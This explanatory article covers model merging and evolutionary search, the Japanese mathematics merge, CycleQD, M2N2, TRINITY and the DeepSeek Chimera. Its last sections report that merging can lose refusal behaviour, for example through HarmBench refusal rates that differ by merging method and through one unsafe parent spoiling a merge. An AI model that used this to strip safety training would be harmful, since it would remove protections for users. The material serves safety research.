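# Predicting, Auditing and Tracing AI Models Made by Merging or Evolutionary Search

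## How trained models are combined

Model merging builds a new AI model by computing its internal numbers from those of existing models, with little or no further training. It is the best-known way to combine models, and it spread once developers began to publish complete language models for anyone to download. Hobbyists took it up early. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) reported that merged models had come to dominate the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable language models, and that many people regarded merging as "a form of black art or alchemy".

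A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A language model "of 7 billion parameters" has about 7 billion of them. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over enormous amounts of text, to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. This expensive stage produces a pre-trained model. Developers then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as worked mathematics problems or helpful answers to questions. Several groups can fine-tune the same pre-trained model for different purposes. The resulting models are siblings, and the pre-trained model is their *base model*. When somebody combines models, whether or not they share a base model, each ingredient is a *parent model* and the result is a *combined model*.

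### Mixing, stacking and routing

The usual way to combine parents is to mix their weights. The parents must share an architecture, with the same arrangement and dimensions of layers, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. A formula then combines each set of counterparts into a single weight. The resulting *merged model* is as large as one parent and takes the same amount of compute to run. Song and Zheng (2026) note in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that this is its advantage over an ensemble, which runs several models and pools their predictions.

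A *layer-stacked model* rearranges whole layers without changing their weights. Language models pass text through a few dozen layers in sequence, and a stack might use the first twenty layers of one parent followed by the last sixteen of another. Enthusiasts call this frankenmerging. Akiba and colleagues point out that because the method doesn't average weights, the parents need not descend from the same base model, and the result can have a depth that neither parent had. However, a layer just after a splice receives a kind of input it was not trained on. In preliminary tests, Akiba and colleagues found that some arrangements, especially repeated or reordered runs of layers, hurt performance.

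Routing keeps the parent models intact and adds a component, the router, that picks one or a few of them to handle each request or even each word. The system must store all the parents but need not run them all at once. Mixture-of-experts models apply the same idea inside a single network. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, has eight blocks of expert weights at each routing point and uses two at a time. When the router chooses between intact models, an examiner can test each parent separately. This makes the system easier to examine than a merged model, which does not contain its parents as separate objects.

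Combining models differs from further training, which needs data and gradients, which show the direction in which to adjust each weight. Mixing replaces the weights with values computed from other weights, and stacking changes only the order in which layers run. Routing leaves the parent models unchanged, though the router may need training. However, people who merge models commonly choose settings by testing several on held-out examples, so data still influences the result, and some fine-tune the merged model afterwards.

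### The formulas

The simplest way to mix weights is a weighted average. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the complete lists of weights of two parents, and λ for a number between 0 and 1:

merged = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here λ is a *merge coefficient*, the number that multiplies a parent's contribution. At λ = 0.5, each merged weight is halfway between the parents' corresponding weights.

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the changes in the weights instead. Subtract the base model's weights θ₀ from those of a fine-tuned model and the difference is a *task vector*, τ = θ − θ₀, a list of everything that fine-tuning altered. Task arithmetic adds such lists back to the base:

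merged = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

When the coefficients sum to one, the base cancels out and this is the weighted average again. But they can take other values. Setting each to 1 adds every change in full, and a negative coefficient subtracts a change. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. The same arithmetic can be used to subtract desirable behavior. They also added task vectors for image-recognition tasks. A model built from two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of the two models fine-tuned for those tasks, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2%. Part of the explanation may be that the task vectors were close to orthogonal,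 meaning that they altered the model in largely unrelated directions.

Trouble starts where task vectors overlap. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, described two kinds of interference. Many entries in a task vector are small changes that do little for the task, and averaging them in dilutes an important change that another parent made to the same weight. Parents may also push a weight in opposite directions, so that the changes partly cancel. The name TIES stands for trim, elect sign and merge, and the method runs as follows:

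1. Trim. In each task vector, keep the k% of entries that are largest in absolute size and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the surviving entries of all parents. The sign of the total, plus or minus, is the elected sign.
3. Average. Take the mean of the entries that have the elected sign, leaving out zeros and entries of the opposite sign. Multiply the result by a scale λ and add it to the base weight.

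Across eleven task-specific models, Yadav and colleagues found that trimming the task vectors to their top 20% of entries gave about the same performance as using the full vectors.

*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DARE (drop and rescale), which thins a task vector by deleting entries at random, each with probability p, and multiplying the rest by 1/(1 − p). At p = 0.9, roughly nine entries in ten are deleted and the others grow tenfold. The expected value of an entry τ is unchanged, since p · 0 + (1 − p) · τ/(1 − p) = τ, so the sums that a layer computes over thousands of inputs stay about the same. The thinned vectors still have to be merged with task arithmetic or TIES. Yu and colleagues could delete 90% of the entries with little loss, and 99% in a model of 70 billion parameters. This held while the entries were tiny, usually within 0.002 of zero.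 DARE stopped working after continued pre-training, when changes reached around 0.03. Because the deletion is random, reproducing a DARE merge exactly requires the random seed as well as p.

A *merge recipe* consists of the parent models, the merging method, the coefficients and the other settings. People choose recipes by intuition, by trying a grid of values, or by evolutionary search.

### A worked example

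Take a model with only four weights, and two parents, A and B, with that model as their base.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Task vector of A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Task vector of B | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Task arithmetic, both coefficients 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| TIES, top three entries, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.25 |

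The sign conflict is in weight 1, which A raised by 0.4 and B lowered by 0.2. Task arithmetic adds half of each change to the base, so the merged weight is 0.1 above the base, a value that neither parent had. TIES adds the two changes, gets +0.2, and elects the positive sign. It then drops B's change because it is negative and averages what remains, which is just A's change of 0.4. The merged weight is therefore 1.4, the same as in A.

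For weights 2 and 3, only one parent has a nonzero change. Task arithmetic halves that change, while TIES leaves the zero out of the average and keeps the full change. For weight 4, both parents changed in the same direction, so both methods give the mean of 0.2 and 0.3.

Trimming removed nothing here because each task vector has only three non-zero entries. If the recipe had kept only the top two, trimming would have removed B's −0.2 and A's −0.1 before the sign election, and weight 3 would have returned to its base value.

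Versions of the same method also differ. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives a formula for TIES that divides by the total number of parents, whereas the original divides by the number that agree. With the same inputs, its formula would give (1.2, 0.7, −0.25, 0.25). The label "TIES" on a model's download page is therefore not enough to determine how the weights were merged.

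Merging doesn't guarantee a better model. Hitit and colleagues merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Of the six methods they tested, only plain task arithmetic reliably produced gains, generally of less than 1% on average. TIES scored close to the base model, but they ran it at λ = 0.1, which keeps the merged weights very near the base, so the result may be due as much to the setting as to the method.

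### Why a common ancestor matters

All of these formulas assume that a point somewhere between two sets of good weights is also good, which is false for two arbitrary networks. The standard check is to measure the loss along the straight line between the two parents' weights. The *loss barrier* is the highest loss on that line minus the average loss of the two parents. When the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, a term Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*.

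Frankle and colleagues copied image classifiers at their random starting point and trained the two copies on the same data in different orders. In every network but the smallest, the error along the line between the trained copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. This barrier practically disappeared when the copies shared the first 3% of training in one small network, or the first 20% in a larger one. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights had no barrier between them, while models trained from scratch did, even when they began from identical random weights. The usual explanation is that pre-training brings the weights into a broad basin of low loss and fine-tuning keeps them there, so averaging two fine-tuned models gives another model with low loss.

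Unrelated parents are also hard to merge because their neurons may be in different orders. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2). Another network may compute the same function with the neurons in the opposite order, (0, 2) and (2, 0). Averaging the two layers gives two identical neurons, (1, 1) and (1, 1), which loses the distinction both networks relied on. A layer of n neurons has n! possible orderings, and nothing makes independent training runs arrive at the same one. Siblings mostly avoid this problem because they inherit their neuron order from the base model.

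Researchers have begun to correct the mismatch. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports a barrier of 1.69 when vision transformers trained on small images are averaged directly, and none after a learned alignment. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) searched for changes of internal coordinates that align two networks without changing either one's function. They found nearly barrier-free paths between language models with 160 million parameters, and small barriers between models with billions. The search uses data and gradients, so this kind of merging requires optimisation. Low loss on encyclopedia text is also weaker evidence of a successful merge than tests showing that the parents' skills survive. Still, the claim that unrelated parents cannot be averaged applies to plain averaging,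 and it may not hold up over time.

Models with a common ancestor do not always merge well. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of a model identically, except that they slightly disturbed the weights of one copy during training. This could produce a loss barrier between copies of a language model, and longer pre-training sometimes made it worse. The distance between the parents' weights does not reliably predict such problems. Song and Zheng give a bound under which the loss at the midpoint can exceed the parents' average by at most (L/8)d², where d is that distance and L limits how sharply the loss surface curves. The bound gives only the maximum damage, and among fine-tuned language models Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between distance and barrier.

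How the parent models were trained also matters. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) examined pairs in which one model answers directly and its sibling reasons at length before answering. On its measure, the two were unusually far apart, by 7.9% at 4 billion parameters and 3.8% at 30 billion. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models of 0.8 to 4 billion parameters for up to five times the ideal duration. The barrier between siblings grew throughout but stayed moderate. They trained small add-on matrices, which limit how far a model can drift, so full fine-tuning might produce a larger barrier.

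### What a user or examiner needs to know

A model can have a low loss, meaning it predicts well on average, even after it has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Safety testers therefore measure refusal directly. A *static refusal test* gives the model a fixed list of harmful requests, each once, and scores whether it complies. In an *adaptive test*, the tester or an automated attacker adjusts the requests in response to the model being tested. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests to which the model gives a compliant, harmful answer. It can be lower than the share of requests the model doesn't refuse, because a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer.

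The merging method alone can change such scores a lot. Kozodoi and colleagues merged the same five 4-billion-parameter parents by simple averaging and with TIES, then tested the merged models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The averaged model refused 25.5% of the requests, while the TIES model refused 53.5%.

Someone who downloads a merged model may get little more than a file of weights. For the TIES merge above, the file would hold (1.4, 0.9, −0.3, 0.25). The user will want to know about *inheritance*, meaning whether B's skill survived the loss of its change to weight 1 and whether the model picked up a defect from either parent. A developer deciding whether to merge would want to predict this from the parents and the recipe. Whether the uploader names A and B as the parents or names none, an examiner has to ask if the model's *provenance*, the true record of the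 models and operations that produced it, can be proved. An examiner who has the base model can subtract its weights from the merged model's to recover the total change, (0.4, 0.4, −0.1, 0.25), but infinitely many pairs of parents would give the same four numbers.

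## How evolutionary search chooses a combination

Choosing a merge recipe by hand soon becomes impractical. Three parents with two settings each give six numbers to choose, and trying every combination of ten values for each would mean building and testing a million models. An evolutionary search might test a thousand, using the scores of the early ones to choose which settings to try next.

### The loop

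The search starts by writing the recipe as a list of numbers. For a task-arithmetic merge of two parents, the list is just the two coefficients, say (0.5, 0.5). The developer usually fixes the parents and the merging method in advance, so the search can find only recipes that such a list can express. Then it repeats a cycle:

1. Propose. Draw a batch of lists at random from around the current best guess. The batch is the *population*, and each pass through the cycle is a *generation*.
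2. Build. Merge the parents according to each list, which gives one complete model per list.
3. Score. Run every model on a set of questions and turn the results into one number, such as the share of correct answers. The rule for computing this number is the *fitness function*.
4. Shift. Move the region from which the next batch will come towards the lists that scored well.

When the budget runs out, the developer keeps the best-scoring model.

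None of these steps needs gradients, so the search can optimize a count of correct answers. Such a count has no useful gradient because a tiny change to a coefficient usually leaves every answer the same. But the search does not account for anything the fitness function omits. If the score is accuracy in mathematics, a recipe that stops the model from refusing harmful requests loses no points unless the developer adds a refusal test.

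### CMA-ES

The proposing and shifting steps usually use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws candidates from a cloud of points with a centre, a size and a shape. After each generation, the centre moves to an average of the better candidates, weighted towards the best.

Suppose the cloud for a two-coefficient recipe is centred on (0.5, 0.5), and the two best candidates of the first batch are (0.60, 0.72) and (0.54, 0.66). With weights of two-thirds and one-third, the new centre is (0.58, 0.70). Both coefficients are higher in both candidates than at the old centre, so CMA-ES also stretches the cloud along that diagonal, and the next batch will contain more candidates in which the two rise together. The covariance matrix is the table that records how widely each coefficient varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The cloud also grows, making the steps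 longer, if the centre keeps moving in the same direction, and shrinks if successive moves cancel out.

For n numbers, the table has n² entries, or 36 for a six-number recipe. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025) report in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* that the amount of computation is on the order of n³. CMA-ES therefore suits short recipes, but in this form it could not set billions of weights one by one.

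### The Japanese mathematics model

The best-known evolved merge comes from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. Sakana AI (2024) reports that its researchers first tried to merge Japanese and mathematics models by hand but found no good recipe. Akiba and colleagues described the evolved merge in a preprint in March 2024 and in a journal version with further experiments in January 2025.

Akiba and colleagues used three parents with 7 billion parameters each, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma was a Japanese model, and WizardMath and Abel were English mathematics models. The test was 250 school-level word problems from GSM8K, a standard English collection, translated into Japanese. For the search, they translated the other 1,069 problems in GSM8K's test portion. They avoided the training portion because the mathematics parents had already been trained on it. An answer counted only if the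 final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese, so the score reflects both mathematical skill and choice of language.

They mixed the weights using DARE followed by TIES (DARE-TIES). For each parent, the search set a merge coefficient and a density, which is the share of the task vector that DARE keeps. All six numbers started at 0.5. Their rule for population size, 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋, gives nine candidates per generation for n = 6 numbers, so their 1,000 trials amount to about 111 generations. Each candidate answered all 1,069 search questions. Picking the best of 1,000 inflates the winner's score on those questions, so the reported result comes from the separate test.

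Searching for a way to stack layers was harder. Two models with 32 layers each provide 64 layers to choose from. If each of 60 steps could use any layer or none, there would be 65⁶⁰ possible paths, or about 10¹⁰⁹. Akiba and colleagues reduced this number by listing all the layers of model A, then all those of model B, and using three copies of that list in a row, which made 192 slots. CMA-ES works with continuous numbers, so each slot had a number, and its layer was included when that number was above zero. This left 2¹⁹² arrangements, about 6 × 10⁵⁷.

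The search also set scaling factors, which multiply the input to a layer just after a splice to bring it closer to the range the layer was trained on. The factor stayed at 1 where a layer followed its usual neighbour from the same model. The search began with the first copy of model A's layers switched on, because random stacks mostly produce nonsense and would have wasted trials. It ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, and Akiba and colleagues kept the version that did best on 200 questions held back from the search.

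They also tried using the evolved weight mix as one of the parents in the layer search. The table gives the scores and an average over nine tasks that measure general ability in Japanese.

| Model | Parameters | Japanese mathematics (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 7B | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Evolved weight mix of all three | 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 |
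| Evolved layer stack, Abel and Shisa Gamma | 10B | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Evolved layer stack, weight mix and Shisa Gamma | 10B | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| TIES without search | 7B | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE-TIES without search | 7B | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Layer stack without search | 9B | 0.0 | 16.1 |

The cleanest comparison is between the evolved weight mix and DARE-TIES without search. Both used the same parents and method, so the 16.8-point difference comes from the settings. Each unsearched merge used only one set of values, taken from a popular merging tutorial. The result therefore shows that the settings matter a lot, but not that CMA-ES finds better settings than 1,000 random guesses would.

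Adding the layer search to the weight mix raised the score by 3.2 points, or eight questions out of 250. On a test that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of about three points, so the gain could be due to chance. The extra layers also made the model larger and lowered its general Japanese score.

Akiba and colleagues also used the 1,069 questions to fine-tune each parent. The best result was 43.2%, from WizardMath. That model's general Japanese score fell from 60.1 to 55.9, whereas the evolved weight mix scored above all three parents.

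The result also held with other parents. When Akiba and colleagues replaced WizardMath with a mathematics model under a more permissive licence, the evolved mix scored 52.4%. They also tried two 13-billion-parameter parents, which scored 13.2% and 8.0% on their own. The evolved weight mix of these two scored 31.2%, and a layer stack built on top of it scored 34.0%.

In another experiment, they merged Shisa Gamma with the language component of a model that answers questions about images. On a Japanese test that measures overlap with reference answers, the original image model scored 14.3 and the evolved mix scored 19.7. Without search, TIES scored 16.0 and DARE-TIES scored 9.4, although DARE-TIES had beaten TIES in the mathematics experiment. Someone who chose DARE-TIES with default settings because of its mathematics results would have ended up with a worse model than the original image model.

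### Why the evolved recipes worked

The winning weight mix gave the three parents similar coefficients with a sum close to 2, so it amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. It also kept a much larger share of Shisa Gamma's task vector than of the others. Shisa Gamma descends from a model that had continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. Akiba and colleagues conjecture that DARE works poorly on changes that large, and that keeping more of the entries limits the damage. This is plausible, but it is based on one winning recipe. They also tried longer recipes, with separate settings for different groups of layers, but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to the small number of questions used in the search.

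To test how much the choice of parents mattered, the researchers added irrelevant models to the pool, including German, Arabic and biomedical ones. With the coefficients normalised to handle the larger pool, merging the original three parents scored 50.0%. Adding one, two and four irrelevant models gave scores of 46.8%, 46.8% and 48.4%, differences too small to interpret on 250 questions. Adding eight lowered the score to 40.8%. An ideal search would have lost nothing, since it could have set the irrelevant models' coefficients to zero. The search therefore worked with a few irrelevant models in the pool, but it did not fully filter out eight in 1,000 trials.

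The scaling factors were essential to the layer stacks. When Akiba and colleagues set them all to 1 in the finished 10-billion-parameter stack, performance fell by more than 20%. In the larger experiment, a stack without scaling scored 26.4%, below the 31.2% of the weight mix it was built from.

The order of the parents also mattered. With the 13-billion-parameter models, a stack that started from the mathematics model scored 23.2%, and one that started from the Japanese model scored 12.8%. (Akiba and colleagues describe the two orders the other way round in their text, but their table and their diagram of the better stack both put the mathematics model first.) On general Japanese, the Japanese-first stack did better, scoring 61.1 against 46.6. The search begins with one parent's layers switched on and cannot swap the order, so its result depends heavily on which parent the developer starts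 with.

The better stack skipped layer 30 of the mathematics model. When Akiba and colleagues removed only that layer from the original parent, its score rose from 8.0% to 10%. They concluded that stacking works partly by removing layers that harm performance on the task, but this removal accounts for only 2 of the 15 points that the stack gained. They also compared individual answers and found that in some cases the parent had reasoned correctly but in English, while the stack answered in Japanese. In others, the parent had misunderstood the Japanese question or made a reasoning error, and the stack had not. These comparisons don't explain how the borrowed layers improved the answers, and Akiba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't thoroughly understand why stacking helps. The scaling trick also failed when one of the parents had gone through much longer fine-tuning, possibly because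 that parent's internal features had ended up in a different order.

### Keeping a varied population

CMA-ES samples candidates from a single distribution, which it adjusts to improve a single score. This becomes a problem when a model needs several skills, because the search may discard a candidate that is excellent at one skill but poor at the others before combining it with another candidate.

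Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, used a search method that can keep a model that is weak at one task if it has an unusual mix of other skills. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 into three specialists, for Python programming, database queries and operating-system tasks. CycleQD stores models in three grids, one for each skill. In the programming grid, a model's position depends on its database and operating-system scores, and each cell holds the model with the best programming score found so far among those with roughly the same position. A model that programs poorly can therefore stay in the grid if no better one has similar scores on the other two tasks. The other two grids rank models by database and operating-system skill in the same way. The search takes the grids in turn, for 1,200 generations in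 total.

CycleQD makes a new model by averaging the task vectors of two models from a grid, using random coefficients. Repeated averaging alone could produce only linear combinations of the three original specialists, so CycleQD also mutates each new model. It breaks each matrix in the task vector into its main directions of change, then scales each direction by a random factor. At the end, it merges the top model from each grid into one.

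| Method | Average over the three skills (%) |
|---|---|
| Best single specialist | 45.6 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 46.7 |
| Coefficients set by CMA-ES | 46.9 |
| Coefficients set by NSGA-II | 51.6 |
| CycleQD without mutation or preferential selection | 49.4 |
| CycleQD | 52.4 |

Here CMA-ES was hardly better than a plain average, in contrast to the Japanese experiment. NSGA-II, an older algorithm, treats each skill as a separate goal and ranks a candidate lower only if another is at least as good at every skill and better at one or more. NSGA-II came within a point of CycleQD, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from not reducing three skills to one number too early. Adding ordinary random noise to the weights lowered the average from 49.4% to 48.5%, while mutation along the main directions raised it to 51.7%. The final model still scored lower than the database specialist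 on database queries, with 38.2% against 42.4%.

In earlier searches, the developer decided in advance which weights shared a coefficient, for example by giving each layer its own. M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), a method from Abrantes and colleagues, lets the search set these boundaries. It merges two models at a time and cuts the full list of weights at a random point. It mixes the parents in one ratio before the cut, such as 70 to 30, and in the opposite ratio after it. The new model joins the population if it beats the worst member, and later merges cut it again in other places. Repeated merges can build up complicated boundaries between groups of weights, but only where those boundaries help.

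M2N2 maintains variety by splitting a limited amount of credit for each question among the models that answer it correctly. If ten models answer a question correctly, each gets a tenth of a point, but if only one does, it gets the whole point. A model that solves questions few others can solve can therefore outscore one that solves many easy questions. When choosing a partner for a merge, M2N2 favours models that do well on the questions the first parent gets wrong.

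Abrantes and colleagues tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models descended from Llama 2, one specialised in mathematics and the other in tasks on a simulated shopping website. They gave each search method 1,000 evaluations and averaged the results over three runs.

| Model | Mathematics | Shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
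| CMA-ES, one coefficient per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| M2N2 with fixed boundaries | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| M2N2 without partner choice | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |

M2N2 has the best average, but it lost almost half of the mathematics parent's score. Someone who needed a mathematics model would be better off with the parent, or even with the CMA-ES merge. The movable boundaries added about two points to the average. Choosing partners added half a point, which is less than the variation between runs.

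### Making the score cheaper

Almost all the compute in these searches goes to scoring candidate models. The Japanese weight mix required more than a million answers from candidates. In *MERGE³*, Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025) estimated that the search would take over a month on a single high-end consumer graphics card. They cut the compute needed for scoring about fifty-fold by testing each candidate on a small random sample of the questions and predicting its performance on the rest.

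The predictions use item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed for tests such as the SAT. It gives each question a difficulty β and a list α of the abilities it calls for, and gives each model a list γ of the abilities it has. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·γ + β))

Mencattini and colleagues estimated the questions' values from public leaderboard results, and the parents' abilities by having each parent answer the full set once. They assumed that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents' abilities, λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂. They estimated λ₁ and λ₂ from a candidate's answers to the sample alone, then used the formula to predict its answers to the remaining questions.

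For example, suppose a candidate answers 20 of 1,000 questions and gets 12 right, and the formula gives an average probability of 0.55 for the other 980. Its estimated accuracy is (12 + 539)/1,000, or 55.1%, nearly all of which is predicted. If the parents' skills interfere with each other when merged, the weighted-sum assumption is wrong and the prediction may be too. Mencattini and colleagues accept that this happens, but argue that the assumption only has to hold for merges that improve on their parents, since those are the ones a search is meant to find. Across five benchmarks, their estimates were closer to the full scores than those of standard methods that do not use the parents' abilities. On the Japanese mathematics problems, a search using 2% of the data produced a model competitive with one evolved on the full set.

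The same group built this into Mergenetic, a free software library (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, *Mergenetic*, 2025). It offers 19 evolutionary algorithms and six merging methods, and can score candidates on samples of questions with or without the predictions. A user chooses the merging method, the fitness function and the algorithm's settings (*Model Merging*, 2026). Minut and colleagues repeated the Japanese experiment in outline with just 100 search questions, and report accuracy 10 to 20% higher than either parent's. Mergenetic also saves the recipes it tries and their scores, so a developer has a record of how the final model was made.

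### Evolving a coordinator

Evolutionary search can also set up a router between intact models. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this with seven models, counting one model twice because it was used both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The pool included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which were leading commercial models at the time. Their developers do not release the weights, so nobody outside those companies could have merged them.

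The coordinator is a small language model of 0.6 billion parameters with an added output layer. At each turn, it reads the conversation so far, picks a model and assigns it one of three roles. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier checks the result. The process ends when a verifier accepts the answer or after five turns. The search adjusts fewer than 20,000 numbers, about half of them in the added layer. Fitness is how often the final answer is right.

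That is far too many numbers for ordinary CMA-ES, whose covariance matrix would have 100 million entries for the added layer alone. Xu and colleagues used a version that tracks how widely each number varies but not how pairs vary together, so the cloud can stretch along each axis but not diagonally. They argue that ignoring the pairs loses little here because the numbers affect the score largely independently.

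They also compared evolutionary search with random search, which the Japanese experiment did not do. With a similar budget, random search produced a coordinator that solved 37.4% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, while the evolved one solved 61.5%. A standard reinforcement-learning method reached 25.3%. The advantage over random search may be smaller for a merge recipe, because guessing six numbers well is much easier than guessing thousands.

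On four benchmarks not used in the search, the coordinator averaged 54.2, compared with 52.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model. In a separate run on LiveCodeBench with no limit on answer length, it solved 86.2% of the problems, compared with 83.8% for GPT-5 alone. By then the coordinator was sending programming problems only to the three commercial models, so the open models in the pool did not contribute to that score.

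## What a combined model inherits from its parents

A router leaves its models intact, but merging can change or destroy what the parents could do. *Inheritance* means that a combined model has a capability, habit or defect that a parent or the base model also had. To establish inheritance, an examiner must give the same test to the combined model, its parents and their base. Without the base model's score, the examiner can easily credit or blame a parent for something that all the models built from that base share.

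Suppose one parent has a trait that the other lacks, and a developer merges them several times, raising the first parent's merge coefficient a little each time. The trait may grow in proportion to the coefficient, or it may stay absent up to some value and then appear almost complete. Merging may also lose the trait, so that it is missing at every coefficient the developer would want to use. Sometimes the combined model shows a trait that neither parent showed.

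It is hard to prove that a trait is new. The evolved Japanese mathematics model scored far higher than any of its parents, but the mathematics and Japanese skills behind that score may both have come from the parents.

### The DeepSeek Chimera

Most merging experiments use models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In *Assembly of Experts*, Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues (2025) merged two models with 671 billion parameters each. The Chinese company DeepSeek built both parents, R1 and V3-0324, from its model DeepSeek-V3. R1, released in January 2025, writes a long chain of reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before it answers. V3-0324, released in March 2025, answers directly and uses fewer words.

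These are mixture-of-experts models. In 58 of their 61 layers, a gate picks 8 of 256 blocks of weights, called routed experts, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Shared experts process every token, as do the attention weights, which bring in information from earlier in the text.

Klagges and colleagues took weighted averages of the two parents with varying shares of R1. They scored each merge on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. All the merges worked, and reasoning performance tended to rise smoothly with R1's share. Answer length followed an S-shaped curve, rising steeply around an equal mix.

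To find out whether a merge had become a reasoning model, Klagges and colleagues started every answer with R1's opening marker and counted how many answers went on to include the closing marker, which R1 writes when it stops reasoning and turns to its final answer. V3-0324 doesn't produce these markers. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote the closing marker, and merges with a smaller share generally did not. The switch came at about the same point when they merged only the routed experts, even though those merges wrote shorter answers. Because the opening marker was supplied, the count shows whether a merge completes R1's format, but not whether it would begin to reason on its own.

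A small change inside the network may be enough to cause a jump in behaviour. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. If it always writes the token with the highest score, a small rise in the closing marker's score can move it from second place to first, so that the marker goes from almost never appearing to appearing nearly every time. Klagges and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who has tested R1 shares of 0.4 and 0.6 can estimate the reasoning score at 0.5 fairly well, but cannot tell from those two tests at which share the marker will start to appear.

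Klagges and colleagues also looked for which weights the reasoning ability depends on. They merged the parents in equal parts, but only in blocks of weights where the parents differed by more than a threshold, and kept V3-0324's weights for the rest. As they raised the threshold, most of the shared experts dropped out of the merge, followed by the attention weights. The answers became shorter while the scores stayed about the same. The scores began to fall only when the threshold was high enough to exclude many of R1's routed experts.

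The released model, DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, takes its routed experts entirely from R1 and everything else, including the gates, from V3-0324. Routed experts make up nearly all of the 671 billion parameters, so nearly all of the Chimera's weights come from R1. It performs at about R1's level but uses about 40% fewer output tokens. The proportion of weights that a parent contributes can therefore be a poor guide to how much of that parent's behaviour the combined model inherits.

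Klagges and colleagues describe the Chimera's reasoning as "surprisingly compact, orderly" compared with that of its parents, which would be a trait that neither parent had. The compactness is weak evidence for this, because they report that the Chimera's outputs are much shorter than R1's and close in length to V3-0324's, and mixing a long-winded parent with a brief one could easily produce that. Orderliness would be a better candidate, but they report no measurement of it.

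### How unsafe behaviour passes to a merged model

A merged model can also inherit or lose its parents' refusal of harmful requests. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study this, in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They merged groups of specialist models using several popular methods, then judged the merged models' answers to a fixed set of harmful prompts with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. When one of the specialists was unsafe, the merged model could be unsafe too, even if other parents had kept their safety training.

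Their explanation is that merging methods ignore safety, including those that set the coefficients automatically. They therefore treated refusal as one more skill to optimise:

1. An uncensored language model writes a set of harmful questions.
2. Every parent answers each question, and Llama Guard identifies the refusals. One refusal, chosen at random, becomes the reference answer. If no parent refuses, the question is dropped from the set.
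3. Each specialist writes questions in its own field and answers them.
4. An automatic method sets the merge coefficients using both sets of questions.

For the last step, Hammoud and colleagues adapted the evolutionary search of Akiba and colleagues, replacing the fitness function with a loss that is low when the merged model assigns high probability to the reference answers, for both harmful and specialist questions. They also adapted LM-Cocktail, which gives a parent a larger coefficient if it has a lower loss on a few examples. They report that the resulting models kept both their specialist skills and their refusals. However, the second step limits the method to preserving refusals that at least one parent still makes, because it provides no example of how to refuse a request that every parent would answer.

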